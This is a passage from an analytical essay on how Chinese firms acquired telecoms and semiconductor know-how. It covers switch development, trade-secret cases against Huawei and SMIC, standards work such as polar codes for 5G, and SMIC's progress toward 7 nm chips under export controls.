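The HJD-04's developers then advised other Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, and engineers moved between the firms. Emiroğlu cites research by He and Mu that traces four later Chinese switches, including the C&C08 and the ZXJ10, partly to these moves.

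All four switches reached the market within about three years of the HJD-04's approval. That timing fits the idea that know-how passed from Shanghai Bell to the HJD-04 and then to everyone else, but it would also fit if better chips and booming demand had drawn several capable teams into the business at once. ZTE's ZX500 does not fit a simple chain of this kind, because it had a licence a year before the HJD-04 was ready. ZTE may well have learned from the HJD-04 when it built bigger switches, but it did not need the HJD-04 to enter the market. There is good evidence that know-how spread from Shanghai Bell, but how many years this saved is unknown.

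### Rural exchanges

"Market segmentation" in Mu and Lee's title means the division between city and countryside. Foreign firms and their joint ventures concentrated on large exchanges for cities, and their machines cost too much for most small towns and villages. Chinese suppliers could sell to those places without competing directly with the foreign firms.

Small rural exchanges were also good places to learn. They served fewer lines and needed fewer features, and a fault cut off far fewer people than one in central Shanghai would have. Each installation brought in money, and from it the engineers found faults that their own tests had missed. ZTE had 13 per cent of the rural market in 1993, two years before it licensed the ZXJ10, and Huawei also licensed its small switch before its large one.

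The foreign firms neglected the countryside, which gave Chinese suppliers some shelter without a formal ban on foreign equipment, but to win business elsewhere later, the suppliers needed better products. By 2003, Tan writes, they dominated the low end of the telecoms equipment market and competed hard in the middle, where the joint ventures were strongest.

### State support and company research

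The telecoms ministry ran the network and decided which switches could connect to it. Through PTIC, it also had a large stake in the firms that made them. The ministry chose a common signalling system, No. 7, which let exchanges from different makers work together. Emiroğlu argues that this choice helped Chinese newcomers as well as foreign suppliers. With a common system, a provincial authority could try a few Chinese exchanges without replacing the rest of its network.

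Public money and orders helped too. Besides providing funds for the HJD-04, the government supported selected research projects. ZTE received a top credit rating for bank loans in 1994, the year Shenzhen's government designated it a high-tech enterprise. Medeiros and colleagues describe the army as Huawei's customer, political patron and research partner. Huawei said military sales were 1 per cent of its total, while people Medeiros and colleagues interviewed in Beijing suggested 5 to 6 per cent.

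Tariffs probably mattered less to the later competition. They could protect factories in China from imports, but imports had fallen to 5 per cent of the market by 1997, and the joint ventures also manufactured in China. Chinese firms took their next 11 percentage points of market share mostly from those ventures.

Differences among the Chinese firms are harder to attribute to state support. Great Dragon had the best-known Chinese switch, money from the treasury and PTIC as its parent, yet it faded. *Effective Strategies to Catch Up in the Era of Globalization* (Gao, 2011) reports that Great Dragon's revenue peaked in 1997. The firm shipped 63 per cent more lines the next year, according to Pyramid's figures, so prices must have been falling fast or its other business shrinking. Smith-Gillespie blames complicated governance and wasted resources, and notes that the government had spread the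 HJD-04 design among so many small factories that they undercut one another. Shen records quarrels over profits among the original partners. Gao adds that Great Dragon relied on official connections for orders and neglected service, and that some telephone authorities began replacing its equipment with Huawei's and ZTE's in 1998.

Huawei separated research from manufacturing in 1993 and concentrated its money on one product or technology at a time. It also built relationships with staff at every level of its customers' organisations. The state also contributed to its success. In the late 1990s Huawei formed joint ventures with provincial telephone authorities, which bought switches and also managed state-owned equipment factories. The factories could improve their results by making and selling Huawei's products, so the authorities had a reason to buy them. In Sichuan, Huawei's revenue rose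 from about 40 million yuan in 1996 to 500 million in 1997, the first year of its venture there.

Gao compares five firms and relies on interviews conducted after the winners were fairly clear, which makes it easy to find good management at Huawei and bad management at Great Dragon. Optical transmission equipment provides a different check, because it had many of the same Chinese suppliers and the same state customers. In 1999 foreign makers still held 90 per cent of the market for China's national backbone network, which Smith-Gillespie attributes to the equipment's greater complexity. State support and good management evidently achieved more in switches, where the technology was more manageable.

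### Why the joint-venture partners fell behind

PTIC should have been in the best position. It was the main Chinese partner in Shanghai Bell and the parent of Great Dragon and Eastcom, another equipment maker. It had foreign know-how, a Chinese design and close ties to the ministry that ran the network. But none of the three companies became a Chinese leader like Huawei or ZTE.

Shanghai Bell remained a viable business, and joint ventures still had 57 per cent of the switch market in 2000. But Shanghai Bell was set up to make System 12, so it had little reason to develop a rival switch, and its foreign owner had strong reason to discourage one. Local engineers who wanted to design a new switch could do so at a Chinese company, for better pay. The skills that Shanghai Bell taught were therefore more useful to firms that had no foreign product to protect.

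Eastcom shows what could happen when a Chinese manufacturer came to depend on transferred technology. It closed its corporate research department in 1991, when it could obtain key technology from Motorola, and assigned the engineers to support production. It did well for several years, and its 1995 revenue of 3.3 billion yuan was more than twice Huawei's. By 2009 its revenue was only 3.8 billion, while Huawei's had reached 141 billion. The two companies sold different ranges of products, so research policy alone cannot explain a gap that large. Still, Eastcom had no research department to develop the products it needed when its foreign suppliers would not transfer them.

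Alcatel, the foreign partner, eventually took control of Shanghai Bell. RCR Wireless reported that Alcatel was paying $312 million to raise its stake from 31.65 per cent to just over half, by buying out the Belgian government and buying part of the Chinese holding.

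## Mobile networks: Huawei's rise and the theft allegations

After telephone switches, Huawei moved into routers, optical equipment and mobile networks. It now sells more wireless network equipment than any other company, although the United States, Britain and Canada have largely shut it out. Since 2003, American companies and prosecutors have accused it of stealing technology, and in November 2026 a jury in New York convicted it of conspiring to steal trade secrets. The accusations range from a few lines of router code to the specification for a base station, the radio equipment that connects mobile phones to the network.

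### Cisco's router code

Routers pass data between computer networks. Cisco, the leading American maker, sued Huawei on 23 January 2003, alleging that it had copied Cisco's router software and infringed at least five patents. According to Out-Law, Cisco claimed that Huawei had copied even the software's bugs and had tried to recruit Cisco engineers. Shared bugs are good evidence of copying, because teams working independently would rarely make the same mistakes.

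Huawei soon admitted part of this. According to IT World Canada, it told the court that in 1999 an employee had obtained some of the disputed source code from a third party, and that another had used it in development. Huawei said it was removing the affected products from the American market and redesigning them. It had shipped only about 640 routers and switches there by December 2002, most for testing and demonstration.

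Cisco also won an injunction against products containing its code for EIGRP, its own method of choosing routes through a network. The companies then agreed that a neutral expert would examine the rest of Huawei's code, and they ended the case in 2004 on confidential terms.

Cisco's and Huawei's later accounts conflict. In 2012 a Huawei executive, Charles Ding, said the review had found no infringement and that the code had been openly available on the internet. Cisco replied that Huawei had publicly admitted using the EIGRP code, and invited Huawei to publish the expert's report. When Huawei did not respond, Cisco published extracts. In them, the expert concludes that Huawei had electronically copied a routine called strcmp, since even the programmers' comments and spacing matched, and had used code from two Cisco library files. The extracts, which Cisco selected, contradict Ding's account.

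Strcmp compares two pieces of text. Any competent programmer can write such a routine, so the copy matters more as proof that Huawei's engineers had Cisco's files than for the work it saved. EIGRP was more useful, because it let a Huawei router work in a network of Cisco routers. Cisco also accused Huawei of copying its command line, the typed instructions that control a router. Technicians trained on Cisco equipment could then run Huawei's without learning a new system.

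The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) went further and called the routers essentially direct copies. It also alleged that Huawei erased the memory of recalled routers before Cisco could inspect them. If so, nobody can now measure how much code Huawei copied. The copying probably helped Huawei enter the router business sooner, but none of the code was for mobile radio.

### Motorola and the base station

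Motorola's accusation concerned products closer to Huawei's main business. In 2008 it sued Lemko, a small American company, and in 2010 it added Huawei to the case. RCR Wireless' *Motorola expands trade secrets lawsuit to include Huawei* describes the complaint, which alleged that an engineer, Hanjuan Jin, worked for Motorola and Lemko at the same time and sent Motorola source code to Lemko. Customs officers stopped her at Chicago's airport in 2007 with $30,000 in cash and more than 1,000 documents. Motorola claimed that Lemko and Huawei had a secret relationship and that both sold products based on its SC300, a small base station. Huawei said it had only a reseller agreement with Lemko.

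The 2020 indictment describes a second route. It alleges that in March 2003 an engineer at an unnamed American company emailed Huawei's founder a 50-page confidential specification for a base station and wrote that Huawei had asked for it. According to Fierce Network (2026), the company was almost certainly Motorola.

No court has established that Huawei used any of this material. Motorola and Huawei settled in 2011. A judge convicted Jin of stealing trade secrets in 2012 but acquitted her of economic espionage for China. Fierce Network reports that prosecutors dropped the episode from their racketeering case days before Huawei's criminal trial.

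A specification describes what a base station must do, such as how much power it transmits and how it connects to the rest of the network. It would help a competitor set targets but leave most of the engineering to be done. Source code would have helped far more, but in its complaint Motorola traced the code only as far as Lemko. Motorola was also reselling Huawei's wireless equipment by then, so it evidently thought the products good enough for its own customers.

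Hytera, another Chinese company, did profit from stolen radio code. From 2006 it hired Motorola employees and told them to bring proprietary information. According to the Department of Justice, Hytera's engineers used that information, including source code, to develop competing digital radios at a fraction of Motorola's cost. A judge fined Hytera $50 million. Hytera had both the code and people who already understood it, and nobody has shown that Huawei had both for base stations.

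### Antennas, a test robot and a trade-show booth

In September 2009, the small antenna company Quintel presented its technology for improving reception between phones and base stations to Huawei under a confidentiality agreement. The Department of Justice alleged in 2020 that, five weeks after the presentation, Huawei's American research subsidiary, Futurewei, filed a provisional patent application that relied largely on Quintel's ideas. Jurors saw evidence about the application in 2026, according to Law360's *Huawei Used Joint Venture Talks For IP Heist, Jury Hears*. This was real radio technology, but prosecutors put Huawei's income from products using it at about $22 million over roughly seven years, which is small next to the company's revenue of $2.4 billion in 2001 alone.

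T-Mobile's complaint concerned a robot called Tappy, which tested phones by tapping their screens. Huawei asked to buy or license it in 2012, and T-Mobile refused. Huawei staff with access to T-Mobile's laboratory then sent photographs and technical details to colleagues in China who were building their own robot. These evidently weren't enough, because in May 2013 Huawei sent over an engineer to take measurements. Later that month an employee carried one of the robot's arms out in a laptop bag, and the engineer measured and photographed it before T-Mobile got it back.

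Huawei called these isolated incidents. In 2017 a civil jury in Seattle awarded T-Mobile $4.8 million for breach of contract. It also found that Huawei had misappropriated trade secrets, but not wilfully or maliciously, and awarded no damages for that. The Department of Justice then brought a separate criminal case over the robot in Seattle (*Indictment*, 2019). Tappy could have helped Huawei find faults in its phones, but not design a network.

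The 2020 indictment also alleges that staff at a Chicago trade show in 2004 found a Huawei employee in a competitor's booth, apparently Fujitsu's, at night, photographing the circuits of a networking device. Huawei's lawyer later said the company had promptly fired the employee (Neumeister, 2026, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*).

Another allegation concerns a company that designed controllers for solid-state drives. Prosecutors say a Chinese professor obtained one of its circuit boards for research without revealing a contract with Huawei. In an internal document from early 2017, Huawei complained that it lacked "effective engineering methods for reverse analysis" of the chip. Huawei was already a world leader in telecoms by then, so its skill in that field evidently did not make it good at reverse-engineering products from another.

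### The intrusion at Nortel

Nortel, a Canadian company, was one of the world's largest telecoms manufacturers in 2000 but was bankrupt by January 2009. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers had access to its network for most of that time. They used passwords stolen from seven senior managers, including the chief executive, and took technical papers, research reports and business plans. Brian Shields, who led Nortel's internal investigation, traced the traffic to internet addresses in China.

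Nobody has established who the hackers were or who received the files. Shields suspected that the theft helped Huawei, which denied any involvement. An address in China does not identify a company, and the hackers could have worked for a government agency, a rival or themselves.

The files may have helped Huawei, or whoever else had them, by showing which research Nortel thought promising and what prices it planned to offer. But the theft is a weak explanation for Nortel's collapse. The company had overpaid for acquisitions during the internet boom, lost most of its orders when the boom ended and then had to restate its accounts after a scandal.

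### The verdict of November 2026

The criminal case in New York began with charges about Huawei's business in Iran, and prosecutors added the alleged technology thefts in 2020. They replaced the indictment with a narrower one in April 2026 and took 12 counts to trial in September. On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of them, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report that Huawei will appeal and that the judge will sentence the company in September 2027. The penalty could be billions of dollars.

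An official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) said Huawei "built its global empire on a foundation of fraud, theft, and deception". Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, called the acquittals a vindication. The conspiracy conviction establishes an agreement to steal, but the jury did not have to decide how much of Huawei's technology came from theft.

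### Licences, consultants and foreign engineers

Heberlig told the jury that Huawei had paid billions of dollars in licence fees, three-quarters of it to American companies. These fees mostly buy permission to use patented inventions and bring little know-how. Huawei learned more from its partnerships. By 2003 it was developing third-generation (3G) mobile technology with NEC of Japan and software with Microsoft, and it had formed a joint venture with the American company 3Com to make office networking equipment.

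Huawei also paid IBM consultants, who from 1998 reorganised how it developed products. Engineers had often designed a product and only then handed it to the factory and the sales staff. Under IBM's system, a team from all these departments ran each project and had to justify continuing it at fixed checkpoints. IBM had developed these methods to fix its own slow and wasteful projects. They made it easier for a company with thousands of engineers to finish products that customers wanted, though they contained no telecoms secrets.

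Huawei also opened research centres abroad, including one in Bangalore in 1999 and another soon afterwards in Stockholm, where Ericsson is based. Experienced engineers could join these centres without moving to China. When Nortel failed, Huawei hired about 20 of its wireless scientists, according to a 2020 report in Bloomberg Businessweek. One of them, Wen Tong, became head of Huawei's wireless research. Nortel also sold much of its mobile business to Ericsson, and its patents to a group including Apple and Microsoft for $4.5 billion.

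Huawei's own research was far larger than any of this. According to IT World Canada, the company had a research budget of $342 million in 2001, and 46 per cent of its 22,000 employees worked in research. That is about $34,000 per researcher, less than an engineer's salary in California. Cisco spent $3.8 billion on research that year, but the gap in engineering hours must have been much smaller than the gap in dollars.

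According to its annual report, Huawei spent 179.7 billion yuan (about $25 billion) on research in 2024, a fifth of its revenue, and had 113,000 employees working in research. The market researcher Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei had about 30 per cent of the world's telecoms equipment revenue that year, roughly twice the share of Nokia or Ericsson.

### How open standards help a latecomer

A phone from one maker has to work with base stations from another. Since 1998 an association of standards bodies called 3GPP has written the rules that make this possible. Companies propose methods and submit simulations to support them, competitors check the results, and working groups argue until they agree on a text. 3GPP then publishes the specifications free of charge. Companies with patents on the chosen methods normally promise to license those patents to everyone on reasonable terms.

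A newcomer therefore gets a detailed public description of the signals its equipment must send and receive. It can also read its rivals' proposals and hear their engineers' objections, and so learn some of the reasoning that a finished specification leaves out. As with the common signalling system for China's telephone exchanges, an operator can try a newcomer's equipment without replacing the rest of its network.

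The specifications do not cover how to build a good base station. Each manufacturer has to work out how to amplify a signal without wasting electricity, pick a weak signal out of the noise and share capacity among thousands of phones. Huawei put much of its research into these problems. In 2004 it won the Dutch operator Telfort's 3G contract, partly because Telfort was short of space for equipment and Huawei's base station was split into two small units.

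A new generation of mobile standards arrives roughly every ten years, which also gives latecomers a new chance. Huawei had little influence over 2G, whose main patents belonged to companies such as Motorola, Nokia and Ericsson, but it took part in work on 5G from the start. The patent analysis firm IPlytics counted more than 11,000 Huawei contributions to the 5G standard by mid-2019, against about 10,000 from Ericsson. These counts show that Huawei was writing the standard along with the established leaders, though they are as crude as patent counts.

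### Polar codes, from a public paper to 5G

One of Huawei's best-known contributions to 5G began with a paper that anyone could read, published in 2009 by Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Ankara. It introduced a method called polar coding. Noise corrupts some of the bits in a radio signal, so transmitters add extra bits from which the receiver can reconstruct the message. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which data can get through with almost no errors, but his proof did not give engineers a practical way to reach that rate. Arıkan proved that polar coding reaches it for a broad class of channels.

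Suppose a channel loses half of all bits at random. The sender has two bits, *a* and *b*. It first transmits a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then transmits *b* itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out *a*, so it fails three times in four. Once it knows *a*, it can recover *b* from either transmission, so it fails only one time in four. The sender has turned two equal channels into a worse one and a better one, and their total capacity is unchanged. For a channel with loss rate *e*, the new rates are:

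Worse channel = 2*e* − *e*²

Better channel = *e*²

Repeating the step on pairs of the new channels gives loss rates of about 94, 56, 44 and 6 per cent. After many rounds nearly every channel is either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts its data in the good channels and fills the bad ones with zeros that the receiver expects. In this example about half the channels become good, matching the original channel's capacity.

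This was still a long way from a product. Arıkan's decoder decoded one bit at a time, so an early mistake could ruin the rest, and at practical message lengths polar codes did worse than existing codes. In 2011 Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy, of the University of California, San Diego, presented a decoder that kept a list of likely messages, from which a checksum could pick the right one. That work was public too. Huawei's wireless group under Tong had taken up polar codes early, but it still had to adapt them to messages of many lengths, design circuits that could decode them quickly and persuade 3GPP that they worked.

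Huawei got only part of what it wanted. In November 2016, 3GPP chose polar codes for 5G's control channels, which carry short instructions between phones and base stations. For the main data channels it chose LDPC codes, which Robert Gallager had invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960 and which Qualcomm and others supported. Huawei gave Arıkan a medal in 2018.

Every telecoms company had access to the same paper in 2009. Huawei benefited because it had people who could see how to use the mathematics, and enough money to work on it for years without knowing whether 3GPP would adopt it. Some of those people had developed their skills at Nortel.

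### How much did theft matter?

Prosecutors argued that Huawei used crime to gain a competitive advantage (Neumeister, 2026, *In closings, Chinese tech giant Huawei is cast by prosecutors*). The 2020 indictment alleges that stolen designs cut Huawei's research costs and let it develop products faster. Huawei could then have charged less, won more orders and spent the profits on further research, so even a small theft in 2000 might have had large effects by 2020. The indictment also alleges that in 2013 Huawei set up a bonus scheme for employees who obtained competitors' confidential information. If that is right, the known cases may be a small sample of what was taken.

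Still, the known cases are a poor match for what Huawei became good at. The best-documented copying was in routers, and the T-Mobile robot tested phones. The Quintel technology earned little. Only the Motorola and Nortel material might have helped Huawei's mobile network business much, and the evidence that Huawei used it is the weakest of all the cases. Motorola and Nortel also had legal use of all their own know-how and employed the people who created it, but neither is in the mobile network business today.

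In the opinion article *Huawei versus the US*, Saunders (2026) asks why so much of the alleged wrongdoing is old. Most of the telecoms episodes fall between 2000 and 2013, when Huawei still had leaders to copy. By the time it was helping to write the 5G standards, it had much less to take, because nobody had a finished 5G system. This only modestly supports the view that stealing was mainly useful early on, since recent thefts may not have come to light yet.

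State finance probably mattered more to Huawei's sales abroad than any of the stolen material. China Development Bank agreed in 2004 to provide $10 billion in credit for Huawei and its customers, and raised this to $30 billion in 2009. The credit let operators in poor countries buy networks they could not have paid for upfront. Operators in rich European countries also bought from Huawei, but because of its prices and, increasingly, its quality rather than the loans.

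On this evidence, theft saved Huawei some time in routers and perhaps in early radio equipment, but was probably not decisive to its success in mobile networks. Strong evidence that Huawei built its base stations from Nortel's or Motorola's files would change that judgment.

### The cut-off from TSMC

Huawei designed many of its most important chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and paid TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in chip fabrication, to make them. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, but this did not stop TSMC from supplying it.

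In May 2020 the American government closed that route. Any factory in the world now needed a licence to use American equipment or software to make chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC could not run its advanced factories without American equipment, so it stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries in September. In August the government extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy substitutes.

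Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Sales of phones and other consumer products halved, partly because Huawei had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Sales to network operators fell by only about 7 per cent. Huawei had stockpiled chips, and base stations can use older, less efficient chips more easily than phones can because they do not run on small batteries. The network business still suffered indirectly. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after its security agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement chips.

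In 2020, Huawei had a finished design for a 5 nm phone processor, the Kirin 9000, and the engineers who had created it. But once TSMC stopped deliveries, no factory willing to accept the order could make the chip. Huawei has since recovered much of its revenue and moved into chipmaking.

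## Processor chips: licensed production lines, hired engineers and SMIC

After TSMC stopped making its chips, Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) of Shanghai, China's largest and most advanced chipmaker. SMIC has obtained know-how through licences, partnerships, hired engineers and, as a California jury found, misappropriated trade secrets. It still trails TSMC by several years, but earlier Chinese attempts at chipmaking, which relied mainly on imported production lines, did much worse.

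### Imported production lines

In 1965 China's chip industry was well ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's, according to John VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019). But state laboratories did the research and separate factories did the manufacturing, which made it hard to move new technology into production. The Cultural Revolution then disrupted both. By 1985 state factories had bought 24 second-hand production lines abroad for 1.3 billion yuan, but only one factory, No. 742 in Wuxi, met its production targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date, with yields as low as 20 to 40 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a typical established process.

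The government next concentrated its money on a few firms. Under Project 908, part of the 1991–95 five-year plan, it gave the Wuxi factory's owner, Huajing, 2 billion yuan and arranged a partnership with the American company Lucent, which supplied a process for features of about 0.9 micron (900 nm). VerWey puts the time from idea to production at eight years. Chinese accounts usually say that officials took two years to approve the money and three to negotiate the imports, while construction took only two. When production began in about 1998, the process was roughly ten years old, and leading firms had reached 0.25 micron.

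Project 909 went faster. The State Council approved it on 29 March 1996, according to Semiconductor Digest. By early 1999, a joint venture between Shanghai's Huahong and Japan's NEC was making memory chips on a 0.35-micron process. NEC copied the layout of an existing plant and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. These engineers had the necessary skills, but VerWey notes that the arrangement also limited how much knowledge spread to Chinese firms. The venture lost 700 million yuan in one year when memory prices fell, and Huahong later changed its partner and its business.

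### SMIC and TSMC's trade secrets

Richard Chang founded SMIC in 2000. He had worked at Texas Instruments and then run a Taiwanese chipmaker, Worldwide Semiconductor, until TSMC bought it. SMIC was foreign-owned, but it received a five-year tax holiday and loans from Chinese state banks. It had 122 employees at the end of 2000 and began volume production in 2002.

Experienced staff could explain some of that speed. TSMC offered a further explanation when it sued SMIC in California in December 2003. According to TSMC (2003), the complaint alleged that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them for trade secrets. Taiwanese prosecutors had seized an email in which an SMIC officer asked a TSMC employee for six process flows (ordered lists of manufacturing steps), along with the process targets and equipment types. The officer explained that "we need a lot of material to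 set up the new operation".

In 2004 TSMC submitted sworn statements from former SMIC engineers. One estimated that SMIC had copied 90 per cent of its 0.18-micron logic process from TSMC, though it is not obvious how anyone would measure such a percentage. Others said that SMIC staff called the TSMC material "BKM1", for "Best Known Method 1", to disguise its origin. TSMC also examined an SMIC chip bought on the open market and reported that its features strongly resembled TSMC's and bore little similarity to those of Chartered Semiconductor, the only company known to have licensed such a process to SMIC. The chip comparison is better evidence than the estimate, although it too comes from TSMC.

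SMIC's finance chief publicly called the suit meritless, but TSMC says that statement was later retracted. The companies settled in January 2005, with SMIC agreeing to pay $175 million over six years and each company allowed to use the other's patents until the end of 2010. In TSMC and SMIC's *Settlement Agreement* (2005), SMIC neither admitted nor denied liability. TSMC promised not to sue over the information SMIC was already using in processes of 0.15 micron and larger. SMIC had until 31 July 2005 to remove TSMC's information from its processes of 0.13 micron and smaller, and it had to deposit documents where TSMC's outside lawyers could inspect them.

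TSMC sued again in 2006, claiming that SMIC was still using its secrets at 0.13 micron and below and had copied TSMC documents down to the typing errors. SMIC argued that TSMC had duped it into their earlier settlement, but a judge rejected that in February 2009 (Coe, 2009, *SMIC Not Defrauded In TSMC Deal Dispute*). In November a jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade secret claims (LexisNexis, *TSMC v. SMIC*), and the two companies settled before the jury decided on damages. TSMC (2009) announced that SMIC had accepted a judgment against it and would pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid. SMIC also gave TSMC about 8 per cent of its shares.

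The evidence that SMIC used stolen know-how is therefore much stronger than the evidence against Huawei over mobile radio. The information probably helped SMIC start production quickly, but it did not enable the company to develop new processes alone. SMIC told investors in its *Annual Report of Foreign Private Issuers* for 2009 that it still depended on technology partners to advance its processes and expected to keep needing licences for advanced wafers.

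### Why a recipe does not guarantee yield

A process recipe specifies a machine's settings for processing a wafer, such as the gases, temperature, pressure and duration. An advanced chip can need more than a thousand steps, and they affect one another. If one machine deposits a film that is slightly too thick, the next may not etch all the way through it. Engineers can lengthen the etch, but that may damage the layer underneath. Machines of the same model also behave a little differently and drift as their parts wear, so engineers have to tune each one and keep retuning it.

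Small differences at each step have a large effect on the result. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps, and each one leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips undamaged:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips undamaged, only about 37 per cent of the finished chips work. If each step leaves 99.99 per cent undamaged, about 90 per cent work. Two factories with these yields could be following the same written recipe, and their success rates at any one step differ by only nine chips in 10,000. This calculation assumes that all the steps are equally risky and independent. In a real factory, a few steps may cause most of the losses, and one fault can lead to others.

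Engineers need a lot of wafers to find faults this rare. A wafer spends two or three months in the factory, and the electrical tests at the end may show that a chip has failed but not why. A factory with many customers collects this evidence faster than a newcomer and can afford to spend more on acting on it.

Transferring a process is difficult even within one company. Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces an established one as closely as possible, because engineers cannot predict which small differences will matter. NEC did something similar for Project 909. This difficulty may also explain why the SMIC officer asked for equipment types, since a recipe tuned for one etching machine is much less useful on another. A good process flow can still save years of experiments by showing which materials and order of steps work, but the factory then has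 to learn how to get a high yield from it.

### Liang Mong-song and the route to 7 nm

SMIC's most important recruit was Liang Mong-song, who had worked at TSMC for 17 years. After leaving TSMC, he taught at a South Korean university backed by Samsung, then joined Samsung in July 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

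Accounts differ on whether the courts found that Liang had already leaked TSMC's trade secrets. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* says they did, and that the secrets helped Samsung copy TSMC's FinFET process. (A FinFET is a transistor in which current flows through a thin upright fin, with the gate on three sides to reduce current leakage.) Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* says TSMC failed to convince the court that he had leaked them. Samsung did jump from 28 nm to 14 nm while Liang was there, and it won orders from Apple.

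SMIC made Liang co-chief executive in late 2017, and Zafar reports that Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm about two years later. In December 2020 Liang offered to resign because the board had appointed his former TSMC superior, Chiang Shang-yi, above him without consulting him. Liang wrote in his resignation letter that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, which he thought would have taken an ordinary company more than ten. He later withdrew his resignation.

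Liang was defending his record, but SMIC did later ship 7 nm chips. His own figures suggest that SMIC was already capable when he joined, since the reported 200 recruits would have been at most a tenth of the engineers he led. One of the others was Wu Jingang, who had joined SMIC in 2001. Caixin's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) reports that Wu worked on FinFETs and oversaw an important part of the 28 nm process. SMIC had also started a 14 nm research venture with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian institute imec in 2015, two years before Liang arrived. Liang and his team probably saved SMIC several years, but it already had relevant experience when they came.

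SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV, which it has never been able to buy. An immersion DUV machine cannot directly print lines as close together as a 7 nm process needs, so the factory prints widely spaced ridges and coats them with a thin film. It then removes everything except the film on the sides of each ridge, leaving two lines in place of one ridge. Repeating the procedure gives four lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC's newest process uses this method to turn ridges 128 nm apart into fins 32 nm apart. Each extra step adds cost and may ruin the wafer.

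TSMC had used such methods for its first 7 nm process in 2018, so SMIC knew they could work. SMIC's second 7 nm process, N+2, is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. No court has ruled on whether SMIC copied it, and two teams with similar machines and some of the same training would make many of the same choices even without copying.

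The United States blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, and the company said this would make it difficult to produce chips at 10 nm or below. SMIC still shipped its first 7 nm chips in 2021, for cryptocurrency mining, and Huawei used SMIC's N+2 process for a phone processor in 2023. SMIC relied largely on foreign machines it had bought before export controls tightened in 2022.

### The N+3 process

SMIC's most advanced known process is N+3, which Huawei uses for its Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC does not publish a roadmap for its advanced processes, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories that take the chips apart. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process. N+3 is about 38 per cent less dense than Intel's 18A, although its most tightly spaced metal wires are closer together than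 those in Intel's latest processor. Only one layer of N+3 has wires this close, and SMIC also increased density in other ways, such as putting electrical contacts directly above the transistors.

The chip is much less efficient than its rivals. One of Apple's low-power cores performs 20 per cent better on integer calculations than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Apple's cores are also better designed, so SMIC's manufacturing accounts for only part of the gap.

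N+3's yield is unknown outside SMIC and its customers. An analyst at TechInsights, another teardown company, expected "significant yield challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. He based this on how closely SMIC had packed the wires, without a count of working chips. The best-known figure for SMIC's 7 nm processes dates from February 2025, when the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20 to nearly 40 per cent in a year.

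Even an accurate figure would be hard to compare with others, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is:

Yield = e^(−*AD*)

Here *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If a 6 cm² AI chip has a yield of 40 per cent, *D* is about 0.15 per square centimetre. A 1.4 cm² phone processor, the size of the Kirin 9030, would then have a yield of about 81 per cent on the same production line. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty section of an AI chip and sell the rest, and it is unclear from the newspaper's report whether such chips counted as working.

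*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter and net profit 123 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the products SMIC singled out included power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes, so the rise in profit does not show whether the company has caught up in advanced chips either.

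Manufacturing capacity is also short. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes this as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips* (Potkin) reports that Hua Hong, the group that grew out of Project 909, is preparing to make 7 nm AI chips at its subsidiary Huali. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Hua Hong will be able to ask engineers in the same country for help, with no foreign owner withholding the reasons behind the process, so if it still takes years to reach a good yield, missing documents will not be the explanation.

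CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC. The gap is similar when measured by production dates from company announcements and teardowns.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
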